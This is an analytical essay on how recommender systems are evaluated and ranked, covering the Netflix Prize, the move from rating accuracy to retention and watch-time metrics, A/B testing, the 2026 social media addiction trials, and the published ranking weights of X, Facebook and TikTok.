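Netflix also had to decide how much each customer's ratings would count. Five customers had rated more than 10,000 films each, while many had rated fewer than five. Feuerverger and colleagues found that the company had spread the withheld ratings much more evenly across customers than the training data. This gave the most prolific raters less influence on the score, and a different selection could have favoured a different model.

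More than 50,000 people took part. Early on, Brandyn Webb, who worked alone under the name Simon Funk, published a simple form of matrix factorisation that scored 0.8914 on the quiz half, about 6% better than Cinematch. Getting the other 4% took far more complex methods. BellKor's entry for the $50,000 progress prize in 2007 blended 107 separate results to reach 0.8712, according to the blog post *Netflix: Winners and Losers* (2007), which quotes the team.

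On 26 June 2009, a submission from a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos started the contest's 30-day "last call", according to an email that a Slashdot commenter reproduced. Many of the team's rivals joined forces as The Ensemble. On 26 July, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its final predictions, and The Ensemble followed 20 minutes later. Both had an error of 0.8567 on the test half, a 10.06% improvement. The Ensemble's error was larger by one hundred-thousandth of a star, but the rules counted only four decimal places, so the teams tied and the earlier entry won.

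Netflix used some of what it paid for in the contest, though people often say it used none. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* quotes a 2012 blog post in which the company's engineers said they had put two algorithms from early in the contest into production. Blended, the two had an error of 0.88. The engineers first had to make them work with more than five billion ratings instead of 100 million, and adapt as members added new ones.

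Netflix didn't deploy the complete prize-winning system, which blended hundreds of models (FlowingData, 2012). Its engineers tested some of the system's methods on old data and decided the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. The typical error would have fallen from 0.88 to 0.8567 stars, a difference of about a fortieth of a star. By then Netflix was also moving to streaming, where predicted ratings mattered less.

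The contest also gave Netflix a licence to the winning method and a great deal of cheap research. Its chief executive, Reed Hastings, told the *New York Times* that the company was "getting Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour", a remark quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*. Netflix planned a second contest but cancelled it for fear of legal trouble, after researchers argued that outsiders might be able to identify some customers from their supposedly anonymous ratings.

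Hallinan and Striphas (2016), in *Recommended for you*, argue that the Netflix Prize was as much an effort to reinterpret what "culture" means as it was the technical challenge Netflix presented. Engineers in the contest treated culture as something they could sort by calculation. Hallinan and Striphas compare this sense of the word with three established ones traced by the critic Raymond Williams: roughly, the cultivation of the mind, a people's way of life, and works of art.

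The contestants' choices give this reading some support. Netflix let them use outside databases about films, but none of the top teams did, because the extra information didn't lower RMSE. Feuerverger and colleagues suggest that the ratings already contained enough of that information. For winning the contest, a film's director and subject mattered only so far as they affected who rated it highly. But an engineer can predict ratings without believing that ratings are all there is to a film, and the contest alone is little evidence that anyone outside the field came to think of culture differently.

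### When lower error stopped making people happier

Giving a prize for lowering RMSE made sense if people would be more satisfied with a system that predicted their ratings more accurately. Seaver calls this a tacit assumption of the whole period, and it was already failing when Netflix awarded the prize. People rated inconsistently, which limited how far the error could fall, and in user studies, improvements in RMSE beyond a certain point no longer went with higher reported satisfaction.

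One likely reason is that RMSE scores each prediction separately, while people see recommendations as a list. A viewer might give four stars to each of ten Scandinavian detective series and still be unhappy with a home page that offered her nothing else. A more accurate model could predict all ten ratings perfectly and still produce the same page.

In 2012, RecSys, the field's main conference, held a workshop on evaluation "beyond RMSE". The workshop's organisers reported "a general consensus on the inadequacy of RMSE as a proxy for user satisfaction". Two years later, Seaver watched Netflix's head of algorithm engineering show a slide with an enormous "RMSE" crossed out.

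Academic researchers were slower to give up tests on old data. Jannach and Bauer examined 117 recommender papers from two leading AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, and more than 92% used only such tests. Even at RecSys, nearly three in four did. The paper's title refers to Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary who is said to have relied too heavily on measures that were easy to take during the Vietnam War. But most academics don't have a streaming service to experiment on, so for many the alternative was a small user study.

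### From accuracy to captivation

Streaming gave companies another way to judge success. When Netflix mailed DVDs, a star rating was its main sign that someone had watched a film, according to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015). Once it streamed films, it could record what people watched, which device they used, and which recommendations they ignored. Amatriain's *Big & Personal* also lists browsing and searches.

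Companies also began to release software faster. Engineers could change a product every week, or even every day, and see from the logs how people responded. They needed a measure they could update at the same pace, but few people would rate films that often.

Companies turned to what Seaver calls captivation metrics. RMSE compares predicted ratings with actual ones, whereas captivation metrics track people's use of a service over time. Common examples are the number of people who use a service in a day or a month, and "dwell time", the length of a session. These figures mattered so much to start-ups and their investors that companies often displayed them on screens around the office.

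The various captivation metrics can disagree. Imagine that one service has 900 users who each open it once a month, spread evenly over the days, and stay for three hours. Another has 300 users who open it every day for ten minutes:

| Over a 30-day month | Service with occasional users | Service with daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | 900 | 300 |
| Average daily active users | 30 | 300 |
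| Average session | 180 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total time | 2,700 hours | 1,500 hours |

An investor who looks at daily users will prefer the service people use every day, even though the one with occasional long visits does better on every other measure. Even if their users have the same tastes, a team trying to raise daily use might add reminders and short items, while a team trying to lengthen sessions might queue up another episode.

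### Treating people who stay as satisfied

Developers looked in the logs for signs that users were satisfied and settled on retention, the share of people who keep using a service. They already took repeated plays of a song as evidence that a user liked it, so it seemed natural to interpret continued use of a service the same way. Netflix's engineers wrote in 2012 that they now focused on "our members' enjoyment", by which they meant time spent watching and how long people kept paying.

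Seaver argues that equating satisfaction with retention also eased a conflict between developers and business staff. Developers often told him how much they wanted to help users, while business staff wanted to capture them. If satisfied users are the ones who stay, both groups can try to improve the same metric. Mike, the chief scientist at Willow, could therefore say without apparent irony that he served his listeners' interests and was trying to get them addicted.

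Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, both then at Netflix, give an economic argument for the equation. Netflix's revenue then came only from subscriptions, and members could cancel easily at any time. Someone who no longer found the service worth the price would presumably leave, so they considered raising revenue through a better product "fairly equivalent" to raising its value to members.

The argument is plausible for a subscription service, but retention also depends on things other than a member's satisfaction. She may stay because she has forgotten that she is paying, or because her children would complain if she cancelled. She may also leave without wanting to. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that much of Netflix's monthly loss of members came from failed payments, so an expired card could be mistaken for dissatisfaction.

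The economic case is weaker for a service that sells advertising. Its users pay nothing, so they never have to decide whether it is worth the money, and more time on the service brings in more revenue whether or not they are glad they spent it.

### Recommenders as traps

Builders talked so often about hooking and capturing people that Seaver decided to compare their systems with animal traps. In a 1900 survey of indigenous American traps, the Smithsonian curator Otis Mason described a trap as a device for getting animals "to commit incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". Because a trap works only if the animal acts in the way the trap requires, its maker has to study what the animal eats and what tempts it, then build that knowledge into the mechanism. Engineers similarly study logs to learn what keeps people watching, and build what they learn into the recommender.

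Seaver uses the comparison with traps to question a common argument about blame. B. J. Fogg, who founded the Stanford laboratory that helped spread behaviourist ideas in Silicon Valley, defined persuasion as "noncoercive". By this definition, persuasive software leaves people free, while critics say it overrides their will. But a trap relies on the animal's own movements to confine it, which makes it hard to say where persuasion stops and coercion begins. Similarly, a viewer watching with autoplay can stop whenever she likes, but she now has to act to stop rather than to continue.

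Seaver extends the comparison with traps from single features to whole services. As recommendations spread across these services, he writes, users came to live inside them, and he calls infrastructure "a trap in slow motion". Such surroundings limit what people do but also give them things to do. He doesn't think anyone could live free of other people's designs, so he would rather ask how to put such systems to better uses than how to escape them.

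That makes the comparison less helpful to someone deciding whether a particular feature is acceptable. The comparison also fits some of the facts badly, since a listener, unlike a caged fox, gets music and can cancel. A good public library keeps its readers too, so a high retention rate doesn't show whether a service is a trap or something people value.

### Testing a change on live users

To find out whether a new recommender keeps more users, a company has to compare it with the old one. If the company switched everyone over in December and viewing rose, the cause might be the holidays. An A/B test avoids this problem by running both recommenders at the same time on different groups of users, so the holidays affect both groups.

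In 2015, Netflix typically ran each test for two to six months and compared five to ten versions of an algorithm. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that analysts checked whether people watched more from the part of the page that had changed, whether they watched more overall, and whether fewer of them cancelled. Often people watched videos from a new row of recommendations but watched less from the other rows, so total viewing stayed flat.

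A/B test results could override people's judgement. When shown two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*, people often thought the more relevant-looking list was better. That list included the original version of the series. But the other list, which leaned more towards popular titles, won the A/B test. It was better by Netflix's measure of success, though the test didn't show that its titles were more similar to *House of Cards*.

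Retention is hard to use in these tests because so few people change their minds about a service in any one month. A standard estimate of how many users each group needs is:

users per group = 15.7 × r × (1 − r) / d²

Here r is the retention rate and d is the change that the team wants to detect, both as fractions. The number 15.7 follows from two conventions: an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With 90% retention, r × (1 − r) is 0.09, which gives these results:

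| Change in retention | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | About 14,000 |
| 0.5 points | About 56,000 |
| 0.1 points | About 1.4 million |

Detecting a change one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people. A start-up that split 200,000 users evenly between two groups would probably still miss a change smaller than about 0.4 percentage points. Yet small changes are worth having at a large company. Netflix had over 65 million members in 2015, so a gain of 0.1 points would have kept about 65,000 more of them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that retention was already so high that even this gain took a very meaningful improvement.

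Cancellations also take a long time to measure. Netflix preferred to test changes on new members, who weren't used to an older version, but these members had a free first month and seldom cancelled before it ended. A team that releases software every week can't wait months to learn whether a change worked.

Teams use short-term stand-ins for retention, such as clicks or hours watched. Hours can be measured for everyone in a test, including the many people who were never going to cancel. If members average 40 hours over the test, with a standard deviation of 40, a team needs about 157,000 people per group to detect a 1% rise. Netflix chose viewing time because it was strongly correlated with retention, and was suspicious of results when the two disagreed. If retention rose but viewing didn't, analysts usually ran the test again, and the retention gain usually disappeared.

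Counting hours has its own bias, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledge. A recommender that leads someone to a two-hour film gets credit for two hours, while one that leads her to a series with 60 hour-long episodes may get credit for 60, even though each made one good suggestion. Counting the different titles people discover would make the two equal, but that probably gives the film too much credit, since the series may entertain her for weeks. Engineers can't determine from the data how many films a series should count for.

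### Predicting the long term from the first weeks

A more careful stand-in uses data on past members to estimate how early behaviour relates to later retention. For example, a service might find that 92% of people who tried at least three titles in their first two weeks were still members six months later, compared with 80% of everyone else. If a new recommender raises the share who try at least three titles from 50% to 60%, the team can predict after two weeks that six-month retention will rise from 86% to 87.2%.

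The prediction depends on the extra people behaving like those who chose to try three titles. If the new version reached the figure by automatically starting a title whenever someone paused over it, the extra people might be no more likely to stay. People who enjoy a service tend to explore it and to keep it, so exploring and staying can be correlated even if more exploring wouldn't make anyone stay longer. Only a longer test can check this, and a team that has a quick substitute measure will be tempted to skip that test.

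Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, by Bauer, Said and Zangerle, reports on a 2024 seminar. Bart Goethals, who works at both a university and a recommender company, said there that the usual A/B test measures often capture only short-term behaviour. They don't always match what the provider mainly wants, such as revenue. Konstan called for experiments lasting weeks or months, partly because there isn't enough theory to predict the long-term effects.

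Companies' published results from 2026 still rely heavily on listening. Spotify's count of podcast listening outside people's regular habits comes closer to measuring discovery, but it still measures use. Even a perfect forecast of retention would predict only whether people stay, not whether they move toward the long-term goals that Ekstrand and Willemsen want recommenders to serve.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

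YouTube changed its measure of success because the old one had rewarded the wrong videos. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, his team put views above everything else and trained its algorithm to maximise clicks, according to Business Insider. Views soared, but users often switched to another video before finishing the one they were watching.

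Suppose the system shows each of two videos to 1,000 people. One has a misleading thumbnail, and 200 people click on it but leave after half a minute on average. The other gets 80 clicks, and those viewers stay for five minutes. The misleading video gets more clicks, but people spend a total of 100 minutes watching it and 400 minutes watching the other.

In March 2012, YouTube began ranking suggested videos by the time people spent watching them and the videos they watched next. Daily views fell by about 20% overnight. "Everyone was about to go into therapy!" Goodrow recalled in a passage that VideoNuze reprints. By October, YouTube was making the same change to its search results.

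YouTube told video makers that when people watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier". It also cited commercial reasons. More watching gave its partners more chances to earn money, and YouTube, whose viewers watched over four billion hours a month, had "a lot of growing to do" before it could rival television.

Watch time was an improvement on clicks, since a viewer who gives up on a video after ten seconds has probably not enjoyed it. The evidence that the change made people happier is weaker. YouTube reported that viewing time rose immediately, but it had just set the system to increase viewing time. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows why longer sessions alone can't establish whether people are happier.

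### Time-spent goals in court

Documents from American court cases have since revealed some companies' internal targets. In a Los Angeles trial in early 2026, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley argued that YouTube and Meta's Instagram had harmed her mental health as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned executives about how they had measured success.

In 2013, YouTube set a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of getting people to watch a billion hours a day by the end of 2016 (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*). In 2012, it had reported four billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, so the goal required more than a sevenfold increase.

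Goodrow, by now a vice president, told the jury that YouTube was "not designed to maximize time" but to give people the most value, according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). He said that a lot of scrolling would mean the recommendations were failing, because people want to quickly find something to watch. This is a reasonable description of a good recommender, but it is also consistent with a watch-time goal, since a user who finds a video sooner has more time left to watch.

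Lanier also showed an email in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set a goal of increasing time spent by 12%. News reports differ on the email's date and the target's timeframe. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) describes a 2015 email with a target for the following year, while Good Morning America describes a 2016 email with a target over three years. Zuckerberg said the company no longer had such goals.

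Later documents contained "milestones" for daily Instagram use to rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people found the service valuable. He assumed that people do more of what they find valuable, and said that using the proxy was different from giving a team the goal of increasing time spent. Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted. Zuckerberg replied, "I think that that can be true, but I don't think that applies here."

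His distinction has some basis, because a company can forecast use without telling engineers to raise it. But a team that keeps the product versions with the most time spent can increase time spent without anyone giving it that goal. The milestones alone don't show whether Instagram's teams chose versions this way.

Some targets concerned children. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes internal goals to increase the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'* reports that lawyers in a separate case, which several states brought against Meta in Oakland, produced a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent".

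Lawyers for the plaintiffs chose these documents, and reporters quoted only parts of them. The documents are strong evidence that managers at both companies treated time as a measure of success for some years, but much weaker evidence of how any recommender worked. This is because a company-wide target doesn't specify what a model predicts or how its predictions affect a feed.

In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $6 million, and both companies appealed. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* reports that in August Meta agreed to pay almost $18 billion to settle the states' case, while denying wrongdoing. The settlement also requires a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and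 Instagram for users under 18, with a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

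## Writing the ranking formula

A target such as a billion hours a day doesn't tell a computer which of two posts to put first. That depends on the ranking score, which most large services calculate as a weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The probabilities come from data. If the model predicts that someone will like 20% of the posts in some group and she likes 5%, engineers can see that it was wrong and retrain it. They can't use logs to prove a weight wrong in this way, because a weight expresses how much a reply should count compared with a like. People choose the weights, or design the tests used to choose them. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) observe that researchers have rarely studied this choice, despite its effects on what people see.

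### How Twitter scored a post

In spring 2023, Twitter, now called X, became the first major social media platform to publish its formula. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The weights weren't in the code that Twitter released. Staff changed them so often that they kept them in a separate place, and Twitter had to publish them separately too. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media tools, lists them:

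| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Visit to the author's profile, with a like or reply there | 12 |
| Opening the conversation, then replying or liking | 11 |
| Opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes | 10 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback, such as muting the author | −74 |
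| Report | −369 |

Suppose Post A is a photo of a puppy and Post B is a provocative opinion about cyclists. To keep the sum short, suppose the model predicts only three actions for one user:

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.100 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Reply | 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.135 | 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.675 |
| Negative feedback | 0.001 × −74 = −0.074 | 0.005 × −74 = −0.370 |
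| Score | 0.161 | 0.330 |

Post B, the opinion, comes first, although the user is four times as likely to like the puppy in Post A and five times as likely to object to the opinion. If an engineer cuts the reply weight to 5 and keeps the same predictions for the same user, Post A scores 0.076 and Post B scores −0.095, so the puppy comes first. Post B leads only when the reply weight is above about 9.3, and an engineer can't tell from her history whether the weight should be above or below that.

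### What a weight means

Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the posts in the same order, so only the ratios between weights matter. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted analysis of X's newer code, explains that each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. One report therefore didn't cancel 738 likes on Twitter, even though the weight for a report was 738 times the weight for a like. People made a similar mistake about X's 2026 weights, where the ratio is 468. If a viewer has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, X's weight of −234 for a report takes only 0.023 off the post's score, which a 4.7% chance of a like offsets.

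Weights also compensate for rarity, so they don't directly show how much a company values each action. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) cites a comment in X's code saying that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, compared with 0.5 for a like. But if a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the post's score and the copied link adds only 0.02.

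Defining the actions on the list also involves choices. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces parameter names in which Twitter called some clicks "good". One kind of click was good if the reader stayed in the conversation for at least two minutes. A click that led to 110 seconds of happy reading didn't count unless the reader also liked or replied to something. As with the 30-second rule for songs, engineers had to define a good click before a model could learn to predict one.

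Twitter's 2023 system used a "light ranker" to narrow down the candidates before a "heavy ranker" applied the formula above. In *Twitter Algorithm Review*, pashanomics notes that the two seemed to give likes a different weight relative to retweets and replies. The light ranker could therefore drop a post under its own weights before the heavy ranker scored it.

The published numbers also soon changed. In an early reading quoted in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a reply was worth 27 retweets, twice the 13.5 in the later list. Shortly after the release, Narayanan wrote that Twitter had already updated the file once.

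### What X handed over to a model

According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, Twitter's 2023 system relied on hundreds of hand-engineered features. A feature is a number that engineers think will help a model make predictions, such as how often a reader has replied to an author. Earlier versions of the system also had handwritten penalties. Social Media Today lists one that cut a post's reach by 80% for "offensive" text, a term X didn't define.

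X released the code for a very different system on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and a fuller version on 15 May. X (2026) wrote in its notes on the May code that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, now uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict the probability of more than a dozen actions, but the system still combines these predictions in a weighted sum.

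Neither release included the weights. X published those on 13 August, in a file of the settings it was using, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site. Foreground Digital's list matches the figures from Business Insider that Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passes on. Here are some of them beside the 2023 weights:

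| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (formerly retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | Not listed | 20 |
| Following the author | Not listed | 4 |
| Each second spent on the post | Not listed | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for any negative feedback | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −74, as above | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74, as above | −31.2 |
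| Report | −369 | −234 |

X had cut the reply weight to 5, the same change that ranked the puppy post first in the example. If the negative feedback in that example is a tap on "not interested", the puppy post scores 0.107 and the opinion post 0.059 under the August weights.

Narayanan praised the 2023 formula for leaving out the time people spend looking at a post, because people stare at trashy content they would never share. X has since added viewing time to the formula. Ten seconds of predicted viewing adds 0.04 to a post's score, the same as an 8% chance of a like.

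Engineers now use the transformer to describe people and posts and to identify which parts of someone's history are relevant, but people still decide which actions to predict and how much weight to give each one. X seems to have adjusted its weights by hand since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the releases up to early December, the user Mick lists the successive weights for "not interested" as −43.2, −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two increases are exactly 10%, and the latest is almost exactly 5%. Weights learned from data would be unlikely to change by such round percentages.

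The weight of a like rose to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty for "Not interested" fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. Compared with the weight of a copied link, the penalty rose from 2.2 to 2.8 times. Whether X now punishes unwelcome posts more heavily depends on which actions, such as likes or copied links, would otherwise have raised a post's score.

Another change shows even more clearly that people still choose the goal. In July 2026, X decided to show users more posts from mutual followers, the people they follow who also follow them back (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). Engineers did this by raising the reply weight for mutual followers' original posts from 5 to 20. If a mutual follower had written the opinion about cyclists, its score would be 0.809 instead of 0.059. The model would still predict a 5% chance of a reply, but X's staff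 decided that a reply to such a post should count four times as much.

Even with the weights, outsiders can't work out why a particular person saw a particular post. Narayanan explains that this would require the trained models and the data behind them, which Twitter couldn't release without violating its users' privacy. X included a small pre-trained model in May, but it isn't the one that runs the feed. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found the January code of little use for understanding how X works.

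Readers also have to trust that the live system matches the public code. Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The published weights are still much better evidence of X's goals than an executive's description, because anyone can calculate what the weights imply.

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said the change was for users' well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Staff also wanted to reverse a decline in commenting and posting, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2021.

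According to the *Journal*, the company's point system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. It also applied multipliers based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking her cousin's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on it. Without the multipliers, the photo scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A post attacking a politician, with a 5% chance of a like, a 5% chance of an angry reaction and a 4% chance of a significant comment, scores 0.05 + 0.25 + 1.2 = 1.5.

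A long comment earns the same points whether two old friends are catching up or two strangers are insulting each other. Jonah Peretti, then head of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the new weights were helping divisive material spread and so encouraging people to make it. Milli and colleagues also cite a leaked document about European political parties. The parties felt the change had forced them to be more negative on Facebook, which led them towards more extreme policies. Peretti and the parties had an interest in their own reach, but Facebook's staff found similar problems. Internal evidence linked the high weight on angry reactions to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

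Facebook later reduced the weight on anger in stages. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that the company had set it to zero in September 2020 and raised the weight on "love" and "sad" reactions to two likes each. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity on the site held steady. If so, the five-point weight on anger had added little engagement. But removing it would lower the score of the attack on the politician by only 0.25, to 1.25, still above the holiday photo's 0.6, because most of the attack's score comes from the weight on comments.

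### TikTok's formula

TikTok's formula combined probabilities with an amount of time. The *New York Times* reported it in December 2021 from a leaked document that engineers had written to explain the system to colleagues, and Milli and colleagues reproduce it:

score = P(like) × w_like + P(comment) × w_comment + E(playtime) × w_playtime + P(play) × w_play

P is a probability, w is a weight, and E(playtime) is the predicted time someone will spend watching. The document described this formula as a greatly simplified version of the real equation, and the *Times* didn't report any values for the weights.

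Engineers who use watch time must choose whether to measure it in seconds or as a share of the video's length. The formula counts 30 seconds if a user watches half of a 60-second video, but only 24 if she watches a 12-second video twice, so the video she abandoned scores higher on watch time than the one she replayed. Dividing watch time by video length would give 0.5 and 2 instead, putting the replayed video ahead. The report of the formula does not say whether TikTok corrected for length.

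### How teams choose the weights

Employees usually choose weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement, according to Milli and colleagues. In an A/B test, a team might try reply weights of 5, 9 and 13.5 on three groups of users and keep the one with the best results after a month. But 13.5 might produce the most replies and 5 the fewest complaints, so the team must choose a success measure before it can use the test to pick a weight.

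Surveys give the team some evidence that the log doesn't contain. Suppose people say that 60% of the posts they liked were worth seeing, but only 35% of the posts they replied to. The team would then have a reason to lower the reply weight, even if replies keep people on the site. The team has to use judgement for what neither method measures well, such as how publishers will respond once they learn that replies count.

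Milli and colleagues turn these considerations into a mathematical model with three properties for each action. An action is "value-faithful" if people take it much more often on items they would value on reflection than on items they wouldn't. It is noisy if the system predicts it badly, often because there isn't much data. And it is "strategy-robust" if publishers find it costly to manipulate. Leaving publishers aside at first, the best weights for a user follow a simple rule:

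weight of an action ∝ its value-faithfulness / the variance of its predictions

Take likes with a value-faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 6, and clicks with 1 and 1. Likes say three times as much about what she values, but the rule gives them half the weight of clicks, because 3/6 is half of 1/1. The model also shows how often each set of weights would rank the better of two items first:

| Weight of likes : clicks | Better item comes first |
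|---|---|
| Clicks only | 76% |
| Likes only | 81% |
| 3 : 1, in proportion to value-faithfulness | 83% |
| 1 : 1 | 86% |
| 1 : 2, the best weights | 87% |

Using both signals helps more than getting their ratio exactly right. The example also gives a practical reason to rely more on behaviour than on ratings, even if it is no more truthful, because there is much more of it.

The same rule explains why X gives rare actions large weights. If an action's probabilities are all 100 times smaller, the gap between good and bad items is also 100 times smaller, but the variance, which is in squared units, is 10,000 times smaller. The best weight is therefore 100 times larger. Rare actions also provide less data to learn from, so their predictions are usually noisier relative to their size, which lowers the best weight.

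In the model, users are no worse off when publishers can manipulate actions, because the two competing publishers put in equal effort and cancel each other out. Only the publishers lose, since their effort gains them nothing. This result assumes that both find manipulation equally difficult and that it doesn't change how good their items are. But a page that specialises in bait will be better at manipulation than a local newspaper. And if the European parties described their situation accurately, the weights changed what they made as well as how they promoted it.

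Milli and colleagues also used the model to design weights for Facebook from data on about 70 million web addresses shared there. Their weights delivered more value to users than weights that ignored noise. They also reduced misinformation and favoured higher-quality websites, although the researchers hadn't aimed at either. These results are encouraging, but they come from a dataset rather than a live feed, where publishers would have adapted to the new weights.

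Some researchers have tried to avoid setting weights by hand. Their systems learn from data how each action relates to the value people get from an item, and rank by that estimate. Milli and colleagues think companies keep the weighted sum because staff can understand it and use it to steer the platform, and because people may be better than current models at anticipating manipulation. In a recent example, X's software labels "reply bait", meaning posts that push people to reply. According to X's description, predicted replies then don't count towards those posts' ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that this was already in force, because one of the switches isn't in the public code.

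### Rules that apply to the whole list

X's transformer scores each post without looking at the other candidates. This keeps a post's score the same whatever else is in the batch, so the system can store and reuse it. But the formula can't detect when the ten best posts are all by one person or all about one football match, so engineers have to deal with repetition in a later step.

X reduces the scores of repeated authors. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the multipliers as 100% for an author's best post, then 62.5%, 43.75% and about 34%, which fit this rule:

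multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of the author's posts already ranked higher

If someone's favourite author has posts scoring 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36, the second and third drop to 0.24 and 0.16, so another author's post scoring 0.25 would move from fourth place to second. A further step measures how similar posts are, regardless of author, and balances their scores against the variety of the list. X sets this balance at 0.65, on a scale where 1 counts only scores and 0 counts only variety.

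Other adjustments raise or lower the scores of particular kinds of post. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account she does follow. The August code could also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed, to give newcomers a chance. Mick reports that the limit was 50,000 followers by December.

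A rule like this may serve a user's taste, since few people want eight posts in a row from the same author. It may also serve authors, or the company's interest in keeping new authors. The multiplier is the same whichever purpose it serves, and the model's predictions don't determine it.

Filters remove posts altogether. Before scoring, X drops posts that the user has already seen, posts that contain words she has muted, and posts by people she has blocked. These rules follow her stated wishes, and no predicted probability can override them. After scoring, other filters remove spam and violent material. They are stricter for posts by strangers, because stricter filters also remove more innocent posts, and wrongly hiding a post is worse when the user chose to follow its author. The August code also has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, to comply with that country's electoral law.

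### When someone pays for a higher place

Some terms in a ranking formula have a commercial purpose. In the 2023 code, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. If the puppy's owner had subscribed, the photo's score of 0.161 would have risen to 0.322 with the lower multiplier, just below the opinion's 0.330, or to 0.644 with the higher one, far above it. Narayanan warns that doubling a post's score doesn't double its audience, because reach also depends on how users react and how the system responds to them.

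Advertising can change the order of posts that nobody paid to promote. X's software identifies which posts are suitable to appear beside adverts, then arranges the feed to put those posts next to them. A post can therefore move after the formula has ranked it, to benefit the advertiser rather than the reader.

Spotify's Discovery Mode, announced in November 2020, lets artists and labels choose songs to prioritise. Spotify adds that choice as a signal to the algorithms behind some of its personalised listening, such as radio stations and autoplay. In exchange, Spotify charges no upfront fee but keeps 30% of the recording royalties the chosen songs earn in those settings.

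Spotify says this opens promotion to musicians who couldn't afford a marketing campaign. It also says it doesn't guarantee anyone a place, recommends only music it thinks listeners will want to hear, and stops promoting songs that do badly. Critics compare the scheme to payola, the practice of paying radio stations to play records without telling listeners. In June 2021 Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Spotify that the scheme could start a "race to the bottom" in which musicians felt they had to accept lower royalties to be heard.

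The arithmetic of ranking supports their worry. An artist who gives up 30% needs about 43% more plays in those settings to break even (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). She may well get them if she is the only one to join. But if every artist joined and Spotify raised all their scores by the same proportion, the songs would stay in the same order and everyone would earn 30% less. An artist who then left would fall behind the rest.

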